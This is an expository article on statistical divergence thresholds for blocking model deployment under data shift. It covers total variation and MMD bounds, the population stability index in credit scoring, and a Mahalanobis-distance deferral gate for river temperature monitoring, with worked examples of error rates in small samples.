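# Refusing deployment when data have shifted: divergence thresholds and their reliability with small samples

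## What a divergence gate decides, and what can go wrong

A machine-learning model is trained on one set of data and then used on another. A bank fits a scoring model to past borrowers and applies it to new applicants. A hospital runs a diagnostic model that its maker tested on patients elsewhere. If the two populations differ, the accuracy its maker measured may no longer hold, and users may not notice because the correct answers arrive late or never. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

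A divergence gate is one safeguard against deploying a model on data that have shifted. The source is the distribution that supplied the model's training or test data, and the target is the distribution of the data the model receives in use. A divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero when they are the same. The gate compares an estimated divergence between source and target, or one input's distance from the source data, with a threshold. If the value is above the threshold, the gate blocks deployment or sets the input aside.

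The divergence has to be estimated from samples, and the target sample is usually the smaller one because the deployment decision comes before the model has been used much. Fifty target inputs can closely resemble the source sample even when the two populations differ considerably.

### Kinds of shift

Each example consists of an input, such as an applicant's record or an X-ray, and a label, the answer the model should give. In covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In medicine, Dolin and colleagues point to changes in patient demographics and in how a hospital collects its data.

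Concept shift is a change in how labels depend on inputs. New medical guidelines can cause it, because two patients with identical records may receive different diagnoses before and after the change. Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. The standard example is flu in winter, when more patients have flu but they look like flu patients in summer. Label shift normally changes the overall mix of inputs too (more coughs, more fevers), so a gate that checks only inputs has some chance of detecting it. Real changes often combine several types of shift.

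### One input or a whole deployment

Some gates test a single input and others test a batch. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, distinguish the two tasks by the decisions they inform. Finding that one input is very improbable under the source distribution helps to decide whether to withhold one prediction, while finding that a batch as a whole differs from the source helps to decide whether to withdraw the model and retrain it.

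A population shift and an unusual input can each occur without the other. Suppose that 20% of the patients in a model's test data were over 75, and that the model moves to a clinic where 60% are. Every patient there may resemble patients in the test data, so a gate that checks single inputs would have no reason to reject any of them, even though the population has shifted substantially. The source population also produces a few unusual cases, which such a gate may reject even when the population has not changed. A single-input gate has no target sample from which to estimate a divergence. It measures how far one point lies from the source data, and its error rates depend on how often ordinary source points lie that far out.

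### Two divergences

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a source P and a target Q,

TV(P, Q) = sup over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|,

where "sup" (supremum) is the largest value, or the limit that the values approach. TV runs from 0, when the distributions are equal, to 1, when they have no outcomes in common. A TV of 0.10 means that no event, however one picks it, has become more or less likely by more than ten percentage points. Some authors double the number. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) defines TV as twice the largest difference, so a threshold of 0.10 in its convention is a threshold of 0.05 here.

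Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a similarity function, the kernel k, which assigns a number to any two inputs. A common choice, the Gaussian kernel, gives 1 to identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, write the discrepancy as

MMD(P, Q) = √( E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)] ),

where X and X′ are independent draws from one distribution, Y and Y′ are independent draws from the other, and E denotes an average. If the distributions are equal, a source input is on average as similar to a target input as to another source input, and the three terms cancel. If they differ, similarity across the two groups falls behind similarity within them. For many kernels, the Gaussian among them, MMD is zero only when the distributions are equal.

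To estimate MMD, one replaces the averages with averages over pairs in the samples. The version in Liu and Gandy includes each point's similarity to itself, which pushes the estimate up, and this matters when samples are small. With a Gaussian kernel, 50 inputs on each side and no shift, the squared estimate averages 0.04 × (1 − s), where s is the mean similarity of two independent draws. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives a version that leaves out self-pairs and is right on average, though it can be negative. The two versions therefore need different thresholds.

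A threshold also means something different for each divergence. TV is always a difference in probability, but the size of an MMD depends on the kernel, so multiplying the kernel by four doubles every MMD. Other gates use different measures, such as Le Cam deficiency, which is the smallest worst-case TV error achievable when using one family of distributions to simulate another.

### Why a small divergence might protect anyone

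A divergence gate is useful only if a small divergence limits the harm. There is a short proof that it does for TV, given a fixed model whose loss L lies between 0 and B for every input-label pair. If these pairs have density p in the source and q in the target, the change in expected loss from source to target is the integral of L × (q − p) over all pairs.

Let A be the set of pairs that are more likely in the target than in the source. Outside A the integrand is zero or negative, so leaving that part out can only raise the total. Inside A the loss is at most B. Therefore

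target loss − source loss ≤ B × (Q(A) − P(A)) ≤ B × TV(P, Q).

Swapping P and Q gives the same limit on how far the loss can fall. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, B is 1 and the expected loss is the error rate. If the TV between source and target is 0.10, a model with a 5% error rate on the source has an error rate of at most 15% on the target.

*Multi-source Domain Adaptation via Weighted Joint Distributions Optimal Transport* (2020) states this inequality for a target and a weighted mixture of sources. Its proof ends with the integral of |p − q|, which is twice TV as defined above. Restricting the argument to the set A removes the extra factor of 2. No smaller constant would work in general, because a model could have loss B on every pair in A and loss 0 elsewhere.

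The inequality limits only the average loss, so a small group can still fare much worse. Suppose the correct label changes for every member of a group that makes up 5% of the population, and nothing else changes. TV is then at most 0.05 and overall error rises by at most five points, but a model that was always right within the group is now always wrong there. The loss must also have an upper limit. A small TV doesn't protect a lender who could lose any amount on a single default, because even a rare default could cost enough to make the average loss large.

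MMD gives a similar guarantee only under a condition that is hard to check. It is the largest difference in averages between the two distributions over a family of smooth functions determined by the kernel. It therefore bounds the change in expected loss if the loss, as a function of the data, is in that family or is a known multiple of a function that is. A classifier's error jumps from 0 to 1 at its decision boundary, so it is not in the family determined by a Gaussian kernel.

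### What a gate on inputs cannot see

The bound uses the TV between the joint distributions of inputs and labels, but at deployment a gate usually has only inputs. Every event defined on inputs is also an event defined on input-label pairs, so the TV between the input distributions can never exceed the TV between the joint distributions, and it can be far smaller. The two are equal under pure covariate shift, where the distribution of labels given inputs is the same before and after the shift and so drops out of the comparison.

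Outside that case the bound needs another term. The theory goes back to Shai Ben-David and co-workers, who asked in 2007, and again in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, how a classifier that learned from labelled source data would perform on a target with few labels or none. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of slides for a course at Columbia University, gives a version whose main ingredients for a fixed classifier are these:

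target error ≤ source error + TV between the inputs + average disagreement between the source and target labelling rules.

Nobody can estimate the disagreement term from unlabelled inputs. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example in which two features follow the same normal distribution before and after the change, but their relation to the label differs. Even with enough inputs to measure their distribution perfectly, a gate would correctly report a divergence of zero.

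In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage this can do. They built a monitor that needs no target labels for TabPFN, a model that classifies rows of tables. The monitor adjusts the model's last stage to contradict the model's original answers on a new batch while staying correct on a small labelled source set. It raises an alarm when this is easier than it was on known source batches. To simulate concept shift, they permuted the class labels of the test batches and left the inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points across ten datasets. They scored detection by the probability that the monitor rates a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one, where 0.5 is chance. On nine of the ten datasets, this score stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On the tenth it rose from 0.57 to 0.79, which they attribute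 to a sampling step that slightly changed the inputs. A better monitor without target labels would not have detected the permutation either, because it left no trace in the inputs.

In the same experiment, changing only the proportions of the classes barely affected accuracy, but the monitor's detection score was at least 0.92 on seven of the ten datasets. An input gate may therefore also stop a model because of a harmless change. Ginsberg and colleagues say such changes are common because developers deliberately build models to ignore certain differences, for instance by training an image classifier on altered copies of its images.

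Nguyen and colleagues tried to reduce these false alarms by also requiring a fall in the model's confidence. On seven datasets with harmless shifts, the share of shifts correctly left unflagged rose from 50% to 83%, while detection on eight datasets with harmful shifts fell from 80% to 77%. That is a good trade if the model's confidence is reliable, but overconfidence would suppress the alarms that matter most.

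### Two errors and three outcomes

Let t be the tolerance, the largest divergence that the deployer will accept. A false acceptance occurs when the gate permits use although the true divergence exceeds t, and a false refusal occurs when it blocks use although the true divergence is within t. If the deployer's tolerance concerns lost accuracy instead, blocking use because of a large but harmless shift is also a false refusal. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a shift of a given size, which depends on that size and the number of samples.

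Guarantees often cover only one of these errors. The monitor for TabPFN is proven to raise false alarms at a rate of at most 7% when there is no shift and its settings are fixed in advance. The theorem on detection holds only for very severe shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets on which Nguyen and colleagues checked it. The monitor still detected many harmful shifts in experiments, but the theorem does not guarantee detection on those datasets.

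A gate can control both errors if it computes a confidence interval for the divergence, with lower end L and upper end U, and follows this rule:

- permit use if U ≤ t;
- refuse use if L > t;
- otherwise, report that the data do not decide the matter.

Suppose the interval from L to U contains the true divergence with probability at least 95%. If the true divergence exceeds the threshold t, the gate can permit use only when U is below the true divergence, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the true divergence is within t, the gate can refuse use only when L is above the true divergence, which also happens at most 5% of the time. Hore and Barber (2026) use the permitting half of this rule in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*. They conclude that two distributions are similar only when an upper confidence bound is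 within the tolerance.

Whether false acceptances stay limited depends on the deployer's policy for undecided results. Withholding the model until more data arrive keeps false acceptances rare but delays many harmless deployments, while deploying anyway removes the limit. Checking repeatedly as data accumulate also requires wider intervals, because each check is another chance of error.

Many monitoring schemes instead use a two-sample test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. The test starts from the null hypothesis that they do, and rejects it when the samples differ by more than chance would readily explain. Dolin and colleagues' general rule is to reject the null hypothesis if the test statistic exceeds a critical value and to "accept" it otherwise. This is ordinary textbook language for describing a test, but it is unsafe as a rule for permitting use, because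 a test with very little data will seldom reject anything. The scheme also checks for a loss of performance only after the first test has found a significant change, so a weak first test can prevent the more useful one from running. Dolin and colleagues do warn that power can drop when the data have many dimensions.

Liu and Gandy object to tests of exact equality in general. Such a test may fail to reject only because its power is low, and with enough data it will reject in practically every real application, since no two real populations are identical. Their remedy is equivalence testing, in which the null hypothesis is that the divergence is at least some margin, and only evidence against that hypothesis counts as evidence of similarity. A "robust" test instead takes as its null hypothesis that the divergence is at most the margin. With the margin set at t, rejection in the equivalence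 test corresponds to permitting deployment, and rejection in the robust test corresponds to refusing it. If neither test rejects, the matter is undecided.

### A worked example

In a simple example, the inputs have one yes/no feature, such as whether an applicant owns a home, and the source rate of "yes" is known to be 0.30. For a feature with two values, TV is the absolute difference between the source and target rates. If the rate of "yes" among the target inputs is 0.36, the estimated TV is 0.06. The threshold t is 0.10.

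Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, for any true rate, the observed rate among n independent inputs lies within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of it at least 95% of the time. For 50 inputs this margin is 0.19, so the target rate could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.55 and the TV anywhere from 0 to 0.25. For 2,000 inputs the margin is 0.03, and the TV lies between about 0.03 and 0.09.

| Rule | 50 target inputs | 2,000 target inputs |
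|---|---|---|
| Permit if the estimate is at most 0.10 | permit | permit |
| Permit if a test does not reject equality | permit | refuse |
| Three outcomes, from the interval | undecided | permit |

The equality test works backwards, letting the model through when the data are compatible with a shift of 0.25 and stopping it when there is good evidence that the shift is below 0.10. The point estimate gives the same answer in both columns, even though one is based on 18 people saying yes and the other on 720.

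Now suppose the true target rate is 0.45, a shift of 0.15, so the gate should not permit use. With 50 inputs, the point-estimate rule permits use about 29% of the time. A standard test of equality at the 5% level fails to reject, and so permits use, about 39% of the time. The three-outcome rule never permits use with 50 inputs, because its margin alone is wider than the tolerance.

Because of that caution, the gate cannot permit use with fewer than 185 inputs at this tolerance, even if the target is identical to the source. With 500 inputs and no shift, it permits use about 94% of the time. If the observed difference stays at 0.06, it needs about 1,150 inputs to permit use. A less conservative interval would reduce these sample sizes somewhat, but the margin would still shrink only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it would take four times as many inputs.

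Even the permission at 2,000 inputs covers only one feature. The TV between the same summary of two datasets can't exceed the TV between the full datasets, so a large shift in home ownership proves a large shift in the applicants and is enough to refuse deployment. A small shift in home ownership isn't enough to permit it, because the applicants' incomes, debts or ages may still have shifted. Measuring every feature together doesn't by itself solve this, because Hore and Barber prove that for continuous measurements, without further assumptions, a valid upper bound on TV is almost always the useless value 1.

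## Credit scorecards and the population stability index

Lenders have used divergence thresholds since at least 1994. A credit scorecard is a formula, usually a logistic regression, that turns facts about an applicant (income, age, recent credit enquiries) into a score and then into an estimated probability of default. Building a scorecard is slow and expensive, so banks like to keep one for as long as it fits their applicants, according to du Pisanie, Allison and Visagie (2022) in *A Proposed Simulation Technique for Population Stability Testing in Credit Risk Scorecards*.

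The direct way to check a scorecard is to count defaults, which takes months. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that takes on 100 customers whose average probability of default over the next year is 5%. The bank has to wait a year to learn whether about five of them default, and meanwhile it keeps lending on the same scorecard. Lenders therefore compare current applicants (the target) with the people whose data were used to build the scorecard (the source). If the two groups differ too much, the lender investigates, adjusts the scorecard or rebuilds it.

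The comparison can't detect concept shift, such as a rise in defaults among people with the same score during a recession. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) leaves detecting this to other measures.

### The index

The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts applicants into k bins, by score or by a single attribute such as income. A common choice is ten score bins that each held 10% of the source sample. If q_j is the share of the source in bin j and p_j is the share of the target, then

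PSI = sum over bins of (p_j − q_j) × ln(p_j / q_j).

The two factors always have the same sign, so no term is negative. If one bin falls from 10% to 5%, another rises from 10% to 15%, and the other bins don't change, the two terms are 0.035 and 0.020, and PSI is 0.055.

Multiplying out the brackets in the PSI formula gives KL(p, q) + KL(q, p), the sum of two Kullback-Leibler divergences. The first, KL(p, q) = sum of p_j × ln(p_j / q_j), is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities for data that come from p. KL(p, q) and KL(q, p) generally differ, but their sum is symmetric, and statisticians call it the Jeffreys divergence. Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, point out that credit analysts also use this sum, which they call "information value", to measure how well an attribute separates borrowers who repay from borrowers who default.

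PSI also gives an upper bound on the total variation distance (TV) between the binned distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, each of the two Kullback-Leibler terms in PSI is at least 2 × TV², so TV is at most half the square root of PSI. TV is therefore at most 0.16 when the true PSI is 0.10, and at most 0.25 when it is 0.25. The bound does not cover differences within a bin, and it applies to the population value of PSI, which the lender can only estimate.

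### Where 0.10 and 0.25 came from

A PSI below 0.10 is customarily taken to mean a stable population, while a PSI from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation and one above 0.25 calls for action, possibly a new scorecard. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the index's name and these thresholds to a 1994 textbook by E. M. Lewis, *Introduction to Credit Scoring*. Lewis gave the thresholds in an example, without stating a statistical hypothesis or tying them to a sample size or an amount of harm. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, found that the thresholds were used without reference to the rate of false alarms or missed shifts.

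US supervisors do not prescribe thresholds for the population stability index. In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected given changes in clients, products and markets, but specifies no statistic or threshold. The guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators expect it to be relevant mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. One of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In the euro area, by contrast, large banks must report validation results for every approved internal model of credit risk, under the ECB's *Instructions for supervised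 entities on how to complete the form* (2024).

Recent software still includes the 0.10 and 0.25 thresholds. MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, released the function *risk.validation.populationStabilityIndex* in 2026 with these thresholds and no adjustment for sample size. The *psi* function in PDtoolkit, a package for the statistical language R, also returns critical values that depend on sample size, based on Yurdakul's work.

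### PSI when nothing has changed

Suppose that the source sample has n applicants and the target sample has m, and that both come from one population with a share π_j in bin j. The observed shares then differ only by chance. For small differences ln(p_j / q_j) is close to (p_j − q_j) / π_j, so

PSI ≈ sum over bins of (p_j − q_j)² / π_j.

Each difference p_j − q_j averages zero and has variance π_j × (1 − π_j) × (1/n + 1/m). Dividing the sum by (1/n + 1/m) gives, in effect, Pearson's chi-square statistic for comparing two samples. In large samples this follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins because the shares must add up to 1. Hence, with no shift,

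PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × a chi-square variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

The mean of a chi-square variable equals its degrees of freedom, so with k bins and samples of size n and m, PSI averages (k − 1) × (1/n + 1/m) even when the population hasn't changed. With ten bins and 100 applicants in each sample, that average is 9 × 0.02 = 0.18, which is inside the 0.10 to 0.25 range that calls for investigation. About 83% of such comparisons exceed 0.10 and about 19% exceed 0.25. With 10,000 applicants in each sample, 95% of comparisons give a PSI below about 0.003, so chance alone will almost never bring the index near either threshold.

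A large source sample helps only up to a point, because 1/m stays in the formula. If the source is so large that 1/n is negligible and 100 people apply this week, PSI still averages 0.09 when there is no shift and exceeds 0.10 about 35% of the time.

Simulations confirm the formula in large samples. Du Pisanie and Visagie simulated samples of 100,000 applicants with no shift and the source shares known exactly. With ten bins, 95% of the PSI values, multiplied by the sample size, fell below 16.90, compared with 16.92 under the chi-square distribution. At each sample size they tested from a thousand to a million, none of a million simulated comparisons reached a PSI of 0.10. In small samples, the formula underestimates how often PSI crosses a threshold by chance. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples of 50 applicants with ten equal bins and no shift, and PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6%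 of them. They also treated the source shares as known, so the multiplier is 0.02, the same as for two samples of 100.

Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a true PSI of 0.10. With ten bins, the index reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 applicants, but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. They count the second figure as a failure to detect a moderate shift. That is a little unfair to Lewis, who calls only for an investigation at 0.10, so a shift of that size should not trigger the rebuild required at 0.25. The 55% is harder to defend, because the small sample triggers those rebuilds.

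### Choosing the bins

When there is no shift, the average PSI grows with k − 1, so an analyst can change the conclusion by choosing different bins. This table gives the 95th percentile of PSI under no shift, calculated with the chi-square formula.

| Applicants in each sample | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.060 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0034 | 0.0060 |

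With 100 applicants in each sample and no shift, the chance that the index exceeds 0.25 is about 1% for five bins, 19% for ten and 86% for twenty. The last figure is rough because some of the twenty bins may well be empty, and an empty bin in either sample makes the standard formula infinite. Du Pisanie and colleagues found this in a simulation with 10,000 customers. The top bin for outstanding balance had nobody in the source sample and a handful of people in the target sample, although the underlying distribution had not changed.

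Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can hide a real shift. In an example from du Pisanie and Visagie, ten bins that each held 10% of the source now hold 5% and 15% alternately. A quarter of the applicants have in effect changed bins, and PSI is 0.275. Merging the bins in adjacent pairs gives five bins of 20%, exactly as in the source, so PSI falls to zero.

### Error bars for a thin week

Burakov and Sudjianto propose attaching a 95% confidence band to every PSI and acting only if the band stays above zero. They tested this on a sample of about 52,000 loan applications to Home Credit, a consumer lender, comparing the number of credit enquiries per applicant each week with a ten-week reference period. PSI jumped in April 2020, when lockdown cut applications in the sample to as few as 82 in a week, and the band around the jump was very wide. From May, PSI stayed moderately high and its band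 stayed above zero. They attributed the April jump to low volume and interpreted the later rise as real drift.

But a wide band doesn't show that April's applicants were like earlier ones. People who applied for loans during a lockdown could easily have been different, so that week is undecided in the three-outcome scheme above.

The bands have a more basic problem when PSI is near zero, because Burakov and Sudjianto estimate the standard error by treating the differences p_j − q_j as fixed and letting only the logarithms vary. With equal bins and no shift, the ratio of PSI to this standard error is roughly the square root of the chi-square variable from the formula above. The band then excludes zero whenever that variable exceeds 1.96², or 3.84. With no shift, this happens about 92% of the time for ten bins and about 43% for five, however many applicants there are. The case for real drift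 after May therefore depends on PSI having risen above its level in earlier weeks and stayed there, since a band that excludes zero adds little evidence.

### Critical values and a stated tolerance

Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo, an adviser on the dissertation, argued for replacing the 0.10 and 0.25 thresholds with critical values from the chi-square distribution, which adjust for sample size and the number of bins. This controls false refusals but allows more false acceptances. With ten bins and 100 applicants in each sample, a threshold of 0.10 rejects 83% of unchanged populations, but it accepts a population with a true PSI of 0.25 less than 1% of the time, because sampling noise nearly always pushes the index up. A threshold at the 95th percentile, 0.34, rejects only 5% of unchanged populations but accepts the shifted population about 32% of the time.

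Potgieter and colleagues want a test that starts from a tolerable amount of change. Small portfolios are their main worry, and they cite South African banks' disclosures of portfolios with fewer than 100 borrowers. Their Population Resemblance Statistic (PRS) replaces the logarithm in PSI with a simple ratio:

PRS = sum over bins of (p_j − q_j)² / q_j.

The user sets a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable change in any bin's share, and a larger limit Mδ. If the true shares have moved, the sample size times PRS approximately follows a non-central chi-square distribution, which lies further to the right the larger the shift. That gives two cut-offs:

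- rebuild the scorecard if PRS is above a level that it would exceed only 5% of the time under the worst shift within δ;
- keep using the scorecard if PRS is below a level that it would fall under only 10% of the time if the bins had moved by Mδ;
- otherwise, monitor more closely.

Potgieter and colleagues used these adjustable percentages, with M = 2, on anonymised data from a South African lender. One portfolio had 50 borrowers in five grades, with ten expected in each. At one date the counts were 3, 8, 12, 13 and 14, and PSI was 0.227. At the next date the first two counts were 2 and 9, the others were unchanged, and PSI was 0.310. This difference of one borrower moved the portfolio from "investigate" to "rebuild" under the PSI thresholds. Under PRS, the portfolio needed closer monitoring at both dates, and PSI was below the chi-square critical values both times. But Potgieter and colleagues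 computed those critical values as if the source sample also had only 50 borrowers. If they had treated the source shares as known, as they did for PRS, the critical values would have halved and 0.310 would have been significant at the 1% level.

PRS's false acceptance rate can exceed 10%, because that figure assumes that as many bins as possible have moved by the full Mδ. In the portfolio of 50, Mδ is about eight percentage points. If one grade gains eight points, another loses eight and the other three don't change, the same approximation gives about a 25% chance that PRS falls in the "keep using" range.

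The tolerance, δ, is a bigger difficulty. Potgieter and colleagues recommend setting it at a fixed multiple of the standard error of a bin's share, so it shrinks as the sample grows. It is about four percentage points for 50 borrowers in five grades, but only 0.15 points for 10,000 borrowers in twenty. One of their portfolios of 10,000 had between 4.4% and 5.7% of borrowers in each grade, against an expected 5%. Fewer than 3% of borrowers would have had to change grade to restore the expected shares, yet PRS indicated that the scorecard should be rebuilt. A lender that wants δ to reflect its appetite for risk would do better to fix it in percentage points, although a small portfolio may then be unable to show that it meets the tolerance.

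### The case for a rule of thumb

Many lenders have plenty of data. Du Pisanie and colleagues say a typical South African bank can easily score more than 10,000 customers a month for a new product, and a large institution may re-score millions of accounts every month to work out how much to set aside for losses. Tests of exact equality are nearly useless at that scale. In one of their examples, the share of men goes from 50% in a source sample of 100,000 to 50.5% in a target sample of the same size. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gives a p-value of 0.15%. They treated the source share as exact. Allowing for sampling error in both samples raises the p-value to about 2.5%, which is still below the usual 5% level. Du Pisanie and Visagie found a similar problem with the chi-square critical values. With 100,000 applicants, a change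 from 10% to 9.5% in one bin and to 10.5% in another was flagged more than 99.9% of the time.

A fixed threshold on PSI avoids these alarms. With 10,000 or more applicants in each sample, the estimated PSI is close to its true value, so the threshold limits the size of the shift, which is what a lender needs. Whether 0.10 is the right limit is then a business question that can't be settled from Lewis's numbers.

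Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest two measures whose sizes are easier to interpret. One divides the change in each bin's share by √(q_j × (1 − q_j)) and takes a weighted average over the bins, with a suggested threshold of 0.1. The other is overlap, the sum over bins of the smaller of p_j and q_j, which equals 1 − TV. An overlap of 0.80 means that 80% of the probability is in the same bins in both samples, which a loan officer can understand without knowing statistics.

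Neither measure corrects for sample size, which is useful with 100,000 applicants but misleading with 100. If two samples of 100 applicants come from the same population and are sorted into ten equal bins, the effect-size measure averages about 0.11, which is above its threshold, and overlap averages about 0.83.

They compared the measures on simulated portfolios of 10,000 customers with ten attributes. In one portfolio, they changed two attributes with offsetting effects. The share of customers with no credit card elsewhere fell from 50% to 30%, which gave a PSI of 0.20, and a shift in the number of credit enquiries gave a PSI of 0.095. The average predicted probability of default barely moved, from 9.92% to 9.69%. In another portfolio, they shifted six attributes by about five percentage points each, mostly towards higher risk. No shifted attribute had a PSI above 0.025, so all six would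 count as stable under the customary reading, and the effect-size measure missed four of them at its suggested threshold. Overlap was between 0.93 and 0.96 for all six, close to the true 0.95. The average predicted probability of default rose from 9.92% to 10.67%.

Neither change necessarily makes the scorecard wrong, because its predictions already account for these attributes. But a lender worried about the overall level of risk would have investigated only the first portfolio.

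## River monitoring: a distance threshold for single inputs

A lender can collect a month of applications before it calculates a stability index, but some systems have to assess each input on its own. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied one such system, EcoTrust, on the Columbia River at The Dalles, where water above 18°C can harm migrating salmon. EcoTrust uses a fixed model to classify each day as stressful for salmon or safe, based on weather and river-flow measurements but not the water temperature itself. It then either acts on the model's classification or passes the day to a human reviewer. A gate for unfamiliar inputs helps make this decision by comparing the day's distance from the training data with a threshold.

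### When a day goes to the reviewer

Yu and colleagues assign a loss of 100 units to a missed stress day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review, values they chose for illustration. Let r be the probability that the model's answer is wrong. If the reviewer is always right, a review is worthwhile when r times the loss from the error is more than 1. When the model classifies a day as safe, the possible error is a miss, so the day goes to the reviewer if r is above 1%. When the model classifies a day as stressful, the possible error is a false alarm, so the day goes to the reviewer if r is above one third.

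EcoTrust estimates r with a logistic regression on six groups of signals, including the model's confidence and the distance from the training data. The regression was trained on data from The Dalles and may badly underestimate r on another river. EcoTrust therefore raises r to at least one half on any day whose distance exceeds the threshold. Acting on the model's answer then has an expected cost of at least 50 if the answer is "safe" and at least 1.5 if it is "stress". Both are more than the cost of a review, so every day beyond the threshold goes to the reviewer.

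This depends on a nearly perfect reviewer. For a reviewer who is right with probability a, the expected cost of a review is

1 + (1 − a) × (100p + 3(1 − p)),

where p is the model's own probability of a stress day. Suppose a is 0.95. If the model predicts stress, p is above one half and a review costs more than 3.5, while acting on the prediction costs at most 3. The rule therefore never sends a "stress" day to this reviewer, however unfamiliar the input. Yu and colleagues say that the model's possibly corrupted confidence no longer decides whether the fallback applies. That is true with a perfect reviewer, but otherwise p still enters through the cost of review.

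### The distance

The squared Mahalanobis distance of an input x from the training data is

d(x) = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m),

where m holds the training mean of each feature and S is the covariance matrix, which holds each feature's variance and the covariance of each pair. For uncorrelated features, d(x) is found by counting how many standard deviations x lies from the mean on each feature, squaring these numbers and adding them up.

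Correlations between inputs can change the Mahalanobis distance a lot. Suppose a river's flow and water level have a correlation of 0.9. A day on which both are two standard deviations above average has a squared distance of about 4. If the flow is two standard deviations above average and the level is two below, the squared distance is 80, because high flow with low water is very unusual. The Euclidean distance is the same for both days, even in units of standard deviations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives this sensitivity to correlation as an advantage of the Mahalanobis distance.

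EcoTrust calculates d for each of its 1,086 training days, all from before 2011, and sets the threshold at the 95% quantile of those values. The gate needs no labels from a new site, so it can run from the first day.

### Ten other stations

Yu and colleagues applied the model from The Dalles to ten other river stations, where its error rate ranged from 33.6% to 82.8%. The gate flagged every day at every station, so EcoTrust sent every day for review. With a perfect reviewer, this had a cost of 1 per day, the lowest of any policy at eight stations. At the other two, on the Clearwater and the Snake, a method that had learned when to defer had a lower cost. Chow's rule, which refers cases to a human when the model's confidence is low, sent only 8% to 36% of days for review and never had the lowest cost.

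The gate flagged all ten stations at every threshold setting from a 1% to a 20% tail of the training distances. It detected that these were different rivers, but it could not distinguish a station where the model was wrong on a third of days from one where it was wrong on four fifths.

That matters when reviewers have limited time. In one test, reviewers with 95% accuracy checked exactly half of the days, and each method selected which ones. The average daily penalty across the stations was 1.773 with EcoTrust, 1.778 with Chow's rule and 1.865 with the model acting alone. A miss carried a penalty of 100, so the model alone must have missed stress on fewer than 2% of days on average. Nearly all of its errors on new rivers must therefore have been false alarms. Several stations had no stress days in the August–November season, so anyone who knew this could have called every day there safe and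 incurred no penalty.

Yu and colleagues describe the result as a conservative fallback and say that a site that needs 100% review should get local calibration before long-term use. They also acknowledge that the gate does not detect concept shift, that their reviewers were simulated, and that the task is fairly easy. A model given only the month was right on 94.1% of test days at The Dalles, compared with 92.7% for the model they used.

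### Why training points look too close

EcoTrust sets its threshold so that five per cent of the training days lie beyond it. The share is generally higher for new days from the same river, because the training days were used to fit the mean m and the covariance S. Each training day pulled the mean towards itself and stretched the covariance in its own direction, and both effects reduced its distance.

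The size of the effect depends on the number of training points n and the number of features p. If S has the usual divisor n − 1, the training distances add up to

sum of d(xᵢ) = trace(S⁻¹ × sum of (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ) = trace(S⁻¹ × (n − 1)S) = (n − 1)p,

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The average training distance is therefore always p(n − 1)/n, which is just under p.

A new point had no influence on the fit. For Gaussian data with true covariance Σ, its difference from the estimated mean has covariance (1 + 1/n)Σ, and S⁻¹ averages Σ⁻¹ × (n − 1)/(n − p − 2). The average distance of a new point is the product of these factors and p:

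p × (1 + 1/n) × (n − 1)/(n − p − 2).

With 50 features and 200 training points, the training points average 49.75 and new points average about 68.

Quality engineers use one limit for points that helped to fit the mean and covariance and another for later points. *Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter on monitoring industrial processes, bases the first on a beta distribution and the second on an F distribution. In this example, the 95% limits are about 64 and 96. A gate that uses 64 for new inputs flags about 54% of ordinary ones. The chi-square limit, which assumes that the mean and covariance are known exactly, is 67.5, and using it still flags about 46%.

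The following table gives the share of ordinary new inputs beyond the 95% training quantile, calculated from the same two distributions.

| Independent training points | 10 features | 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8% | 54% |
| 500 | 6% | 18% |
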